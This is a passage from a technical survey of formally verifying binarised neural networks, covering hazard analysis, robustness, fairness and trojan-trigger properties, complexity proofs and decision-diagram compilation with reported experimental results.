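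### Composed focal sets can be longer than necessary

Every consistent composed focal set is a sufficient condition for the output, but it may include inputs that make no difference. Using {x1⁺, x2⁺, x3⁻} to explain the output on (+1, +1, −1) would wrongly suggest that all three inputs matter, when only one does. The absence of {x1⁺} from the list also does not show that x1 = +1 is insufficient.

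Circuit designers know this effect as a hazard. *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits* (Ikenmeyer, Komarath et al., 2017) defines it with a third value, "unknown". A circuit has a hazard if its output is the same for all possible values of the unknown inputs, but evaluating it gate by gate still gives "unknown". The paper's example is a multiplexer, which uses a selector to choose between two data inputs. If both data inputs are 1, the output is 1 whatever the selector is, but the simplest multiplexer circuit evaluates to "unknown" when the selector is unknown.

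The usual calculation represents "unknown" by ½, "and" by the minimum and "or" by the maximum. The Sugeno integral uses the same two operations. With x1⁺ = 1, x1⁻ = 0 and the other four input variables at ½, the integrals of every hidden neuron and of y are all ½. Bounding one neuron at a time, as in the first section, also gave "unknown" for this property.

Substitution respects every law of Boolean algebra except the two that make "x and not x" false and "x or not x" true. Besides sufficient conditions, it can produce clauses, which must hold whenever the output is +1. Jukna proves that substitution misses a minimal rule exactly when one of these clauses contains both a variable and its negation and shares no literal with the rule.

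The running network has such a clause. To fire, y needs at least two of its three matches, so h1 or h2 must fire. If h1 fires, x2⁺ or x3⁺ holds, and if h2 fires, x2⁻ or x3⁺ holds. This gives the clause "x2⁺ or x2⁻ or x3⁺", which is true for every input but does not contain x1⁺.

A single neuron never has this problem, because it uses each input with only one sign. Joined neurons also avoid it if, for each input, all paths to the output have the same sign, where the sign of a path is the product of the weights along it. The three paths from x1 to y have products (+1)(+1), (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1), all equal to +1. The composed focal sets therefore contain x1 only as x1⁺, and changing x1 from −1 to +1 can never change y from +1 to −1. The signs alone prove this, without any search. The paths from x2 have mixed signs, and so do the paths from x3. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons,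 all 100 paths from an input would need the same sign, so we should expect mixed signs.

The missing rules can be recovered. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) names consensus as the classical method of finding the minimal rules from a list of sufficient ones. If one rule contains x⁺ and another contains x⁻, their remaining literals together form a new sufficient rule, provided that they do not contradict each other. In the running network, two steps are enough:

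1. {x1⁺, x2⁻} and {x1⁺, x2⁺, x3⁻} give {x1⁺, x3⁻}.
2. {x1⁺, x3⁻} and {x1⁺, x3⁺} give {x1⁺}.

The longer rules are then redundant. On larger networks this can take a lot of computation, because a function can have exponentially many minimal rules. Ikenmeyer and colleagues also prove that even deciding whether a circuit has a hazard is NP-complete.

Rewriting the network so that substitution misses nothing can take just as much work. Jukna considers a function that checks whether an m × m grid of 0s and 1s has exactly one 1 in every row and every column. If zero weights are allowed, a binarised network can compute it with 4m hidden neurons, two for each row and each column. One checks for at least one 1 and the other for at most one, and the output neuron fires when all 4m checks succeed. But hazard-free circuits for the function must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs.

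### Keep the intermediate variables or eliminate them

A verifier can keep the variables for the hidden outputs or substitute them away. Keeping them gives a compact description. Narodytska and colleagues write the network as a conjunction of formulas, one per block, and neighbouring blocks share the variables for the signals between them. With one threshold rule per neuron, the description has one literal per connection. The network in the running example needs four rules with 12 literals in total, and a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs 88,400 literals for its hidden layers. Jia and Rinard build their constraints in a single pass over the weights and can reuse them for every query about the same network.

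Given an input, these rules produce the output in one forward pass. A verifier has to work in the other direction, from a forbidden output to an input that might cause it, and this requires a search. To prove that y is +1 whenever x1 is +1, a solver can assume that x1 = +1 and y = −1 and then try both values of x2:

- If x2 = −1, then h2 fires and h3 is silent, so y has two matches and must fire. This contradicts y = −1.
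- If x2 = +1, then h1 fires, so y can be −1 only if h2 is silent and h3 fires. The first requires x3 = −1 and the second requires x3 = +1, which is a contradiction.

Two cases settle the property here. In a large network the number of cases can be enormous.

Shi and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they build circuits. They first turn each neuron into a circuit that can answer certain questions quickly, then connect these circuits in the same way as the neurons. The combined circuit may no longer answer those questions quickly. They rely partly on decomposability, which means that the parts feeding an "and" gate share no variables. A program can then satisfy each part separately, so it can test the whole circuit for satisfiability in time proportional to the circuit's size. Neurons in a fully connected layer share all their inputs, so joining them generally destroys this property.

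Eliminating the hidden variables gives a description of the output in terms of the inputs alone. Many questions can then be answered without further search, but the description can become very large. For example, a network might have one output neuron and n hidden neurons, where n is odd and every neuron has n inputs and fires when more than half of them match. Substitution then produces 27 combinations for n = 3, 10,000 for n = 5 and about 52.5 million for n = 7. For n = 7, most of the combinations are duplicates or inconsistent, since seven inputs allow only 3⁷ = 2,187 consistent sets of literals. A program can save a great deal of work by removing these as it goes.

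The result is also not always a single threshold rule. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is +1 when exactly one of two inputs is +1. Let h1 be +1 when at least one input is +1, and let h2 be +1 when both are. Let y have weights (+1, −1) and τ = 2, so that y is +1 only when h1 is +1 and h2 is −1. The consistent composed focal sets are then {x1⁺, x2⁻} and {x1⁻, x2⁺}.

No single neuron can compute this function, even with real-valued weights. Suppose that the output were +1 exactly when w1x1 + w2x2 ≥ θ. The inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) would require

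w1 − w2 ≥ θ and −w1 + w2 ≥ θ,

and adding these gives θ ≤ 0. The inputs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) would require

w1 + w2 < θ and −w1 − w2 < θ,

and adding these gives θ > 0, which is a contradiction.

The same construction shows that a list of rules sometimes has to grow exponentially. For n inputs, hidden neuron k fires when at least k inputs are +1, for k from 1 to n. The output neuron has alternating weights +1, −1, +1 and so on, with θ = 1, so it fires exactly when an odd number of inputs are +1. With 30 inputs, this network has 930 connections. Changing any single input flips the output, so every minimal rule has to fix all 30 inputs, and there are 2²⁹ such rules, or about 537 million. Substitution finds all of them, since, as Jukna points out, every circuit for this function is hazard-free.

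A decision diagram for the same function needs only 59 tests, because at each input it has to record only whether the count so far is odd or even. The format therefore matters a great deal when a verifier eliminates variables. *BDD4BNN* eliminates them using diagrams, layer by layer. It joins the diagram for the layers so far to the diagram for the next layer, then removes the variables between them. It also limits each layer to the patterns that the previous layer can produce. In the 30-input example, only 31 of the roughly one billion conceivable hidden patterns occur. In the running network all eight occur, so this limit would save nothing.

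A reduced diagram omits any test whose two branches lead to the same node, so the diagram for the running network is a single test of x1. *BDD4BNN* extracts minimal rules from the finished diagram and calls them prime implicant explanations. These rules are minimal for the set of inputs under study, and a larger set may require longer rules.

### What Baaj and Prade establish about verification

Baaj and Prade name verification as one use of their capacity description. For this use, they establish an exact layer-by-layer representation in which the polarised encoding carries each hidden neuron's output to the next layer. They present no verification algorithm and no experiments, so their work provides no evidence about how large a network a verifier could handle this way.

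They also suggest that Sugeno integrals might describe networks whose signals have more than two levels, such as 8-bit networks, because the integral is defined on any finite ordered scale. The polarised encoding would need to change for these networks, since two variables with exactly one equal to 1 can distinguish only two values.

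## State the property and find out how hard it is to decide

A verifier searches for violations, so its user has to turn the property into a formula that is true exactly when an input breaks it. Let N(x, y) stand for the joined rules from the previous section, which hold when the network outputs y on the input x. Every query then has the form

N(x, y) and V(x, y),

where V describes the violation. If no values satisfy this formula, the property holds.

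A property of the form "if A, then B" is violated when "A and not B" holds. This condition is easy to write incorrectly. The proof by Cheng and colleagues that BNN verification is NP-complete requires an input that has one particular bit at +1 and makes every output −1. In their printed formula, the bit being +1 implies that every output is −1. Any input with that bit at −1 satisfies the implication, whatever the network outputs. Replacing "implies" with "and" repairs the proof.

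### Robustness

Let a be a given input and b the network's output on it. For two-valued inputs, the violation of robustness is

N(x, y) and (x differs from a in at most k places) and y ≠ b.

This means that someone can change the output by flipping at most k input bits. The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of places where they differ, and the Hamming ball around a contains every input within distance k of a. The condition on x is itself a count. For a = (+1, +1, −1) and k = 1, it requires at most one of x1⁻, x2⁻ and x3⁺ to hold. The network in the running example always outputs x1, so flipping x1 is a violation for every input, including this one.

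If inputs have more than two values, the size of each change matters too. Let di be the change in input i, measured in whole steps. There are three common limits:

- l1: |d1| + … + |dn| ≤ ε
- l2: d1² + … + dn² ≤ ε²
- l∞: |di| ≤ ε for every i

With ε = 5, the l1 limit allows one pixel to change by five steps, or five pixels by one step each. The l2 limit allows one pixel to change by five steps, or 25 pixels by one step each. Under the l∞ limit, every pixel can change by up to five steps at once.

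Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) point out in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* that the l1 and l∞ limits are linear, so they fit directly into an integer program. The l2 limit contains squares, but it can also be made linear if each di is a whole number. Let ui,j be 1 if |di| is at least j, and 0 otherwise. Because j² = 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2j − 1), the square of di equals ui,1 + 3ui,2 + 5ui,3 and so on, which turns the limit into a weighted count.

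The limits behave differently when they apply directly to ±1 inputs. Flipping d bits produces a change with l1 norm 2d and l2 norm 2√d, so the l1 and l2 limits each reduce to a Hamming ball. An l∞ limit below 2 allows no change at all, and a limit of 2 or more allows every input.

The effect of a limit also depends on preprocessing. Lazarus and Kochenderfer converted MNIST digits to black and white and tested l∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.3 on the original grey values. If the cut-off is 0.5, a change of at most 0.1 can flip only pixels with grey values between about 0.4 and 0.6. The formula leaves those bits free and fixes the rest. If an image has no pixels in that range, the network's input cannot change, so the image is robust for any network.

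Authors also disagree about which output to compare with. Yang and colleagues use the network's own output on a, as in the formula above. Narodytska and colleagues use the true label, so an image that the network already misclassifies is never robust. They also define a universal version, where the question is whether a single change, applied to every image in a set, causes at least a given share of them to be misclassified. A formula for this needs one copy of the network per image, and all the copies share the same variables for the change.

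### Protected features, equivalence and triggers

Some properties compare two runs. Independence from a protected feature p, such as gender in a hiring model, has the violation

N(x, y) and N(x′, y′) and xp = +1 and x′p = −1 and (all other inputs agree) and y ≠ y′.

This means two people who differ only in the protected feature get different outputs. In the running example, y equals x1, so no inputs satisfy the formula for x2. The network is therefore independent of x2, and also of x3, but not of x1. A feature with more than two values, such as marital status, needs one query for each pair of values, or a single formula that joins the pairs with "or".

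A developer can sometimes prove independence for only part of a model. Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, train several small networks alongside a large one and convert only the small ones into decision diagrams. The combined model answers "yes" whenever any of the networks does. If a small network ignores gender, anyone it answers "yes" for would also get a "yes" if their gender were different and everything else stayed the same. On some benchmarks, the small networks covered more than 94% of the "yes" decisions. The method currently applies only to "yes" decisions, so whether the model rejects someone could still depend on gender.

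Two networks N1 and N2 are equivalent if nothing satisfies

N1(x, y) and N2(x, y′) and y ≠ y′.

When we check whether two networks are equivalent, a solution is an input on which they disagree. Narodytska and colleagues suggest this check for a network that someone has compressed to fit a small device, or that noise or an attacker may have altered. It can also show whether the order of two preprocessing steps matters. The network in the running example is equivalent to a single neuron that copies x1, so its owner could remove the hidden layer.

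A trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network: when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, the network gives the output that the attacker chose. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, write this as

N(x, y) and (xj = tj for every position j in the trigger) and y = target.

They count the solutions because a single solution shows very little. A network with no trojan can also have one, such as an ordinary image of the target class with the trigger pattern added. A more useful yes-or-no query replaces "y = target" with "y ≠ target". If that formula has no solution, the trigger works on every input. In the network from the running example, x1 = +1 is such a trigger for the output +1.

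### Rules for a controller

For a controller, the property usually links a region of inputs to the permitted outputs. An aircraft collision avoidance system, for example, might have to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away. The violation is

N(x, y) and distance ≥ D and y ≠ "clear of conflict".

If the distance is an 8-bit number and D is 192, the condition on the distance is that its two highest bits are both 1. The condition on y holds if any other advice wins, so it is an "or" over the alternatives. A SAT solver accepts this directly, but an integer program needs extra 0/1 variables or a separate run for each alternative.

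The condition can also concern scores instead of the final class. Cheng and colleagues asked whether any image could make a traffic sign network recognise a priority road sign and a stop sign at once, both with high confidence. Checking the last layer alone sometimes settles part of such a query. Suppose this layer takes 100 hidden outputs as input, and the weights of both classes must match at least 90 of them. Each class then has at most ten mismatches, so the weights of the two classes can differ in at most 20 places. If they differ in more, the violation is impossible and no solver is needed.

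### Existence, smallest change and number

A user can ask whether a violation exists, what the smallest change that causes one is, or how many inputs violate the property. The first question takes one query, and its answer depends on the k or ε the user chose.

Shi and colleagues answer the second question by defining the robustness of an input as the smallest number of bits that must flip to change the output. A solver can find this number by repeating the existence query with different values of k. If each query halves the remaining range, ten are enough for 784 inputs. The number is more informative than a yes or no. Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell handwritten 1s from 2s in images of 256 pixels. Their accuracies were similar, at 98.18% and 96.93%, but the average robustness of the test images was 4.47 pixels for one and 2.61 for the other.

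Neural networks learn statistically, so we should expect some violations. Baluta and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both argue that we may therefore learn little from finding out only that a violation exists, which is the case for counting them. However, a plain count gives every bit pattern the same weight. Most patterns of 784 black and white pixels look like noise, so violations could be rare among all patterns but still common among real images.

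### Why the existence question is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. BNN verification is in NP because the evidence is an input that violates the property, which a program can check by running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

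Goyal and Dutta show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a BNN output +1. They start from a Boolean formula made up of clauses and build a network that outputs +1 exactly when the formula is true:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with +1 for true and −1 for false.
2. A neuron with weight −1 and no bias turns a variable into its negation.
3. For each clause with three literals, an OR neuron adds the literals and a bias of 2. If all three are false, the sum is −3 + 2 = −1 and the neuron outputs −1. If at least one is true, the sum is at least −1 + 2 = 1 and it outputs +1.
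4. An AND neuron adds the outputs of all m clauses and subtracts m − 1. If every clause is true, the sum is 1. If one is false, the sum is −1, and with more false clauses it is lower still.

An OR of m inputs is a threshold rule with τ = 1, and an AND is one with τ = m. An input makes the network output +1 exactly when it satisfies the formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a BNN can output +1 would therefore also decide SAT, which is NP-complete.

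The construction relies on missing connections. In a formula with 100 variables, an OR neuron is connected to three of them and not to the other 97. Cheng and colleagues' proof, which needs only one layer, also leaves out connections. Neither proof covers a network in which every neuron is connected to every output of the previous layer with a weight of −1 or +1.

We can extend the result to such networks by giving each variable two inputs, xi and xi′:

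1. In the neuron for a clause, both inputs of a variable in the clause get the sign of its literal. The inputs of every other variable get the weights +1 and −1, so they cancel when xi = xi′.
2. If all pairs are equal, the sum is −6 when the three literals are false and at least −2 otherwise. A threshold of θ = −2 therefore gives the OR of the literals.
3. Extra neurons make sure that the pairs are equal. Two of them check that the sum of all the differences xi − xi′ is at least 0 and at most 0. For each variable j, two more make the same checks with the sign of the j-th difference reversed. If the sum is 0 both before and after this reversal, the j-th difference must be 0.
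4. The output neuron fires only if every hidden neuron fires.

With v variables and m clauses, the network is fully connected and has 2v inputs and m + 2v + 2 hidden neurons. The existence question is therefore NP-complete even for fully connected BNNs with one hidden layer, provided each neuron can have its own threshold, as batch normalisation allows.

These are worst-case results. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every BNN, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, but a particular network can still be easy to verify. In the running example, the path signs were enough to answer a question about x1 without any search.

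### Smallest change and counting

Shi and colleagues show that it is coNP-complete to decide whether an input needs at least k flips before its output changes. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly. Here, that evidence is an input that is fewer than k flips away and has a different output.

For the proof, take a formula f with n variables and add a new variable z. Start from an input on which z is true, so that "f or z" is true. If f is true for every assignment, no number of flips makes "f or z" false. Otherwise some assignment makes both f and z false, and it is at most n + 1 flips away. Asking whether the output withstands n + 1 flips is thus the same as asking whether f is always true, which is coNP-complete when f is an "or" of "and" terms. (Shi and colleagues print a robustness of "at least n + 1", which is one too low for the case where every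 variable has to change.)

Shi and colleagues state the theorem for Boolean functions, but it carries over to BNNs because AND and OR neurons can represent such a formula. It also holds for fully connected BNNs. In the construction with paired inputs, any input with an unequal pair gives −1, and some set of flips changes this to +1 exactly when the original formula has a solution.

The proof works only if k grows with the number of inputs. For a fixed k, trying every combination of flips takes polynomial time, though it is practical only when k is small. With 784 two-valued inputs and k = 5, testing all of the roughly 2.5 trillion combinations takes about 40 minutes at a billion a second. With k = 10, it takes more than 700,000 years.

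Baluta and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Their printed proof has two slips. The OR neuron adds m to a sum of m literals, so it always fires; it should add m − 1 instead. The proof also gives each occurrence of a variable its own input, so the same variable can take contradictory values, which can change the count. Goyal and Dutta's construction avoids both problems because each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input.

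Averaging the smallest change over all inputs is also hard. Shi and colleagues prove this with the formula "f and z". Whenever the formula is true, flipping z makes it false, so every input that satisfies it has a robustness of exactly 1. These robustness values add up to the number of solutions of f, so computing the average is as hard as counting those solutions.

### Occlusion

Goyal and Dutta ask whether occlusion, which replaces the pixels in a rectangular window of an image, can change the class for any placement of the window and any pixel values inside it. This problem is NP-complete. In their proof, the window covers the whole image, and the first layer turns each pixel into +1 if its value is at least 127.5 and −1 otherwise. The rest of the network is the one built from the formula, so choosing the pixel values amounts to choosing an assignment.

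Here too the difficulty comes from size. A 5 × 5 window on a 28 × 28 image has 24 × 24 = 576 positions. If the pixels are black or white, the window has 2²⁵ possible contents at each position, or about 19 billion cases in total, and a fast program can test them all. With 256 grey levels, there are 256²⁵ possible contents at each position, which is too many to test.

If every covered pixel must have the same colour c, the problem becomes polynomial. For a fixed window position, the sum in a first-layer neuron is

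mc + q,

where m is the sum of the neuron's weights inside the window, and q collects the bias and everything outside the window. If q also includes the threshold, the neuron fires when mc + q ≥ 0. As c increases, its output can change only once, at the breakpoint c = −q/m, or never if m = 0. Later layers receive only the outputs of the first layer, so they add no breakpoints.

With 100 first-layer neurons there are at most 100 breakpoints, which divide the possible colours into at most 101 ranges. The first layer's output is constant within each range, so the predicted class is too, and one evaluation per range is enough. Checking the whole image takes at most 576 × 101 = 58,176 evaluations, or about a minute at a thousand evaluations a second.

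Goyal and Dutta test each breakpoint and one colour below the lowest. This works if every m is positive, because each neuron then starts to fire at its breakpoint. If m is negative, the neuron still fires at its breakpoint but stops just above it. For a single neuron with the sum −c + 1, their method tests 1 and 0.9. The neuron fires at both, so the method misses that it stops firing above 1. A safe alternative is to test every breakpoint, one colour between each neighbouring pair and one colour beyond each end. That takes at most 201 evaluations per position, or 115,776 in total.

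Test colours should also be colours that can occur. An 8-bit grey image has only 256 possible colours, so trying them all at every position takes 147,456 evaluations, and the program is simpler than one that uses the breakpoint method. The breakpoint method saves more evaluations when colours have finer steps. If the network makes pixels black or white before the first layer, two colours per position are enough, which takes 1,152 evaluations.

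### Quantised networks with more than one bit

Many deployed networks use numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, study such networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative sums with 0. They compare properties made of linear constraints with properties written as bit-vector formulas, which can refer to individual bits. They also distinguish networks that are already quantised from those given with exact fractions and an instruction to round to a certain number of bits.

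| Network | Linear constraints | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate precision, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate precision, floating-point with fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate precision, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For problems in NEXPTIME, the evidence for a "yes" answer can be exponentially long.

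The higher complexity comes from how the precision is written. "Use 1,000,000 bits" is a few characters long, but it gives every value in the network a million bits. A bit-vector formula can refer to any of them, so a counterexample may be exponentially longer than the query. For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues keep the memory small by reading the numbers one bit at a time and storing only carries and rounding information. Floating-point addition must first shift one number to line up with the other, and when the exponent can have any width, this shift may need too much memory. It is not known whether the general floating-point case is harder than PSPACE.

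An earlier proof of PSPACE-hardness, by Henzinger and others in 2021, led some readers to think that quantisation itself makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer property language. But the increase also requires a separately stated precision, since their table shows that verifying bit-vector properties of an already quantised network is still NP-complete.

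BNNs avoid the problem because their hidden signals have one bit each and the query lists every input bit. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, so verification stays in NP for any property that a program can check quickly on a single input and output.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that the network satisfies the formula, but the formula may not capture what its author wanted. A network that gives the same output on every input is perfectly robust and independent of every protected feature. Independence does not prevent indirect discrimination either, because other inputs, such as a postcode, may reveal the protected feature. Shi and colleagues give an example of a true but undesirable property. Their network for telling 0s from 1s was 98.74% accurate, but on one image, three white pixels were enough to guarantee the answer "0", whatever the other 253 pixels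 were. When they filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, the network still classified it as a 0.

A property can also be true because no input meets its condition. If two constraints on the input contradict each other, the solver finds no violation, and the result looks the same as a real proof. Running the query once without the condition on the output rules this out if the solver finds a solution.

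A proof covers only the inputs in the stated set. Proving that a network is robust around one photograph doesn't establish that it is robust around another. A Hamming ball of five pixels usually excludes the same image moved one pixel to the side, because the move changes many pixels along the edges of the object. For their aircraft controller, Lazarus and Kochenderfer fixed the time until loss of vertical separation, the previous advice and the speeds of both aircraft, so their result applies only to that combination.

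Finally, the deployed program may not compute the network that the formula describes. Even where whole-number sums rule out rounding errors, preprocessing can introduce differences. Lazarus and Kochenderfer tested two binarised controllers that they had trained separately. The one with 8-bit inputs satisfied the property, while the one with full-precision inputs violated it. Because of the separate training, we cannot attribute the difference to the inputs alone, but the result shows that a proof for one version does not establish the property for the other.

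The solver can be wrong too. Yang and colleagues found a bug in their solver when they developed a checker for its proofs. Such a checker confirms that the formula has no solution, but not that the network was translated into the formula correctly. One can test the translation by extending the earlier check of single neurons to the whole network, running the deployed program on many inputs and comparing every hidden output with the value that the formula gives.

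## Compile the joined descriptions into a decision diagram

The most literal way to use the joined rules is to turn the whole network into one decision diagram over its inputs. A program builds a diagram for each neuron, connects these diagrams the way the network connects the neurons, and eliminates the hidden variables. The program can then answer many questions about the network in a single pass over the diagram. Building the diagram is the hard part, because it can outgrow the computer's memory before it is complete.

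### The diagram of one neuron

To evaluate a threshold rule, a diagram only has to keep a running count. It tests the inputs in a fixed order, and each node stands for a number of matches and a number of mismatches so far. A path ends in "true" when it reaches τ matches and in "false" when it reaches n − τ + 1 mismatches, because the remaining inputs can no longer change the result. The diagram for h1 in the running example has four nodes:

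| Matches, mismatches so far | Test | If it matches | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x1 | go to 1, 0 | go to 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | x2 | true | go to 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | x2 | go to 1, 1 | false |
| 1, 1 | x3 | true | false |

The diagram for h2 is the same except that the two branches of each x2 test change places, because h2 has weight −1 on x2.

Before a path ends, the number of matches lies between 0 and τ − 1 and the number of mismatches between 0 and n − τ. The diagram therefore has τ(n − τ + 1) nodes, plus the two end points. For n = 100 and τ = 50, that makes 50 × 51 = 2,550 nodes.

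Membership in a Hamming ball also depends only on a count, the number of pixels that differ, so the same construction covers it. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, an extended version of *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built the diagram for a ball of radius 200 around a 784-pixel image in 0.06 seconds. The diagram has 584 × 201 = 117,384 nodes.

### Neurons with other weights

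When the weights differ in size, the diagram has to keep a running sum instead of a count. Shi and colleagues give two bounds on the diagram's size, one of which applies when the weights and the threshold T are whole numbers. The diagram then has O(nW) nodes, meaning at most a constant times nW, where W is |T| plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This is because the running sum can take a number of values proportional to W at each of the n tests.

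For arbitrary real weights, the number of nodes in the diagram is O(2^(n/2)). After i tests there are at most 2ⁱ different histories, so at most 2ⁱ nodes. These nodes differ only in how much the remaining n − i inputs have to contribute. Those inputs have at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ different sums, which also limits the number of nodes. The two limits are equal after n/2 tests, at 2^(n/2). For 30 inputs this is about 33,000, and for 256 inputs it is about 3 × 10³⁸.

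A developer can convert real weights to integers by multiplying them by a power of ten and dropping the remaining decimals, but each extra digit makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that take 256 inputs and distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Average accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. The shortened weights also define a different neuron, so a proof about it doesn't carry over to the original. The hidden layers of a binarised network don't have this problem because their weights are already ±1.

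### Why joined neurons are hard to query

A program can turn a neuron's diagram into a circuit by replacing each node with "(x and the high branch) or (not x and the low branch)". This circuit is decomposable, so the program can count the solutions of each "and" by multiplying the counts of its two parts.

Joined neurons generally lose this property, as an earlier section explained, so the shortcut fails. In the example network, y is +1 for half of the eight inputs, and x1 is −1 for half of them. If the two conditions shared no variables, both would hold for two inputs. Both actually hold for none, because y always equals x1.

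To restore the shortcut, a program compiles the circuit from the bottom up into a single diagram. For each gate, it combines the diagrams of the gate's inputs by walking through both at once and creating a node for each pair of nodes it meets. Combining diagrams with s and t nodes therefore produces at most about s × t nodes. After each step, the program merges identical nodes and removes tests whose branches lead to the same node.

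In the running network, the steps are as follows:

1. Build the four-node diagrams for h1, h2 and h3. The diagram for y first tests h1. If h1 is +1, y needs "h2 = +1 or h3 = −1". If h1 is −1, y needs both.
2. Combine the diagrams for h2 and h3. The "or" reduces to "x1 = +1 or x2 = −1", and the "and" reduces to "x1 = +1 and x2 = −1". Each has two nodes, and x3 has disappeared.
3. Use the diagram for h1 to choose between them. If x1 is +1, h1 can be −1 only when x2 is −1, and then the "and" holds, so y is always +1. If x1 is −1, h1 can be +1 only when x2 is +1, and then the "or" fails, so y is always −1.

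The result is a single node that tests x1.

Larger networks rarely shrink like this. The diagram of one neuron tracks one count, but a diagram for ten neurons that read the same inputs has to track ten. After 32 of 64 inputs, each count can have 33 values, which allows more than 10¹⁵ combinations. There are only 2³² ways to set the first 32 inputs, so the diagram can have at most about 4.3 billion nodes at that level, which is still too many for most machines.

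Shi and colleagues compile to a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which is more flexible than an OBDD. While an OBDD node tests one variable, an SDD node divides its variables into two groups and lists several conditions on the first group, exactly one of which holds for any input. Each condition leads to a smaller SDD over the second group. An OBDD is the special case in which the first group is always a single variable. SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs, and a program can still combine two of them in time proportional to the product of their sizes, though the diagram can grow exponentially over a long series of combinations.

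### What a finished diagram answers

If the diagram represents the violations of a property, the property holds exactly when the diagram reduces to "false". Otherwise, any path to "true" gives a counterexample. For a fixed variable order, every function has only one reduced OBDD, so two networks are equivalent exactly when their diagrams are identical.

A program counts solutions by working upwards from the end points. "True" has the value 1, "false" has the value 0, and each node gets the average of its two branches' values. In the table for h1, the bottom node gets ½, the two x2 nodes get ¾ and ¼, and the root gets ½. So h1 fires on half of the eight inputs.

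One pass also finds the nearest counterexample to a given input. An end point with the opposite output has distance 0, and one with the same output has infinite distance. The distance at each node is the smaller of two numbers: the distance along the branch that the input takes, and one plus the distance along the other branch. For h1 and the input (+1, +1, −1), the root gets 1, so flipping one input value is enough to turn the neuron off.

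These passes all take time linear in the size of the diagram. Computing the average distance over all possible inputs takes more work. Shi and colleagues start with every input that the network classifies as positive, then repeatedly remove those that a single flip would take out of the remaining set. The inputs removed in round k are exactly those at distance k. Each round combines diagrams many times, so they can grow large even if the original is small.

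### Two accurate networks with different robustness

Shi and colleagues tested this on 16 × 16 pixel black-and-white scans of handwritten digits. Their network sweeps a 3 × 3 filter over the image in steps of two pixels, then a 2 × 2 filter over the result, and a final neuron combines the nine resulting values. No neuron has more than nine inputs, and the weights are real numbers.

The two networks for telling 1s from 2s in the previous section have this design and differ only in their random starting values:

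| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest number needed by any image | 27 | 13 |

Over all possible images, the average robustness differs by a factor of three. For some test images, changing a single pixel changed Net 2's answer. A SAT solver could find the distance for one image, but the averages over all 2²⁵⁶ images require a compiled network.

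However, those averages mostly describe noise. On the test images, Net 1 averaged only 4.47 flips, as reported earlier. Quoting only the larger number would overstate how robust the network is on real digits.

The design of the network also made it unusually easy to compile. Neighbouring neurons share few pixels, and with these filters and no padding, only 13 × 13 = 169 of the 256 pixels can affect the output. The result is therefore weak evidence about fully connected layers, where every neuron is connected to every input.

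### Compile only the region that matters

Most properties concern a limited set of inputs, such as a Hamming ball, and a diagram for that set can be much smaller. BNNQuanalyst, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built for BNNs, uses this together with the layer-by-layer elimination described earlier:

1. Build a diagram for the input region.
2. Build a diagram for each neuron in the first layer and link it to a variable for the neuron's output.
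3. Combine these diagrams with the region. The tool joins the neurons in pairs, then joins the pairs, and so on, which keeps the intermediate diagrams smaller than adding one neuron at a time.
4. Eliminate the input variables from a copy of the result. This leaves the hidden patterns that the region can actually produce, which become the region for the next layer.
5. Treat each further layer the same way, joining its diagram to the earlier ones.
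6. Build one diagram per class, containing the inputs in the region that receive that class.

To eliminate a variable, the program sets it to true in one copy of the diagram and to false in another, then joins the copies with "or".

In the running example, the region "at least two of the three inputs are +1" contains four inputs. h1 fires on all of them, so only four of the eight hidden patterns remain, and the diagram of possible patterns is a single test of h1. With h1 = +1, the output neuron fires if h2 = +1 or h3 = −1. The diagram for the output −1 contains one input, (−1, +1, +1), which is the counterexample from the first section.

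Restricting each layer in this way greatly reduced the running time. On a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, the program took 0.42 seconds for a ball of radius 2. Without the restriction, it had not finished after eight hours.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 networks on digits and small pictures of clothing, using ten images for each network. They shrank the images where necessary and made every pixel black or white. The machine had 20 cores, and each run could use up to 256 GB of memory and eight hours. The following times are in seconds, with 39 parallel workers, and are averages over the images that finished:

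| Inputs and hidden layers | Accuracy | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100; 50, 20 | 71.1% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 50 |
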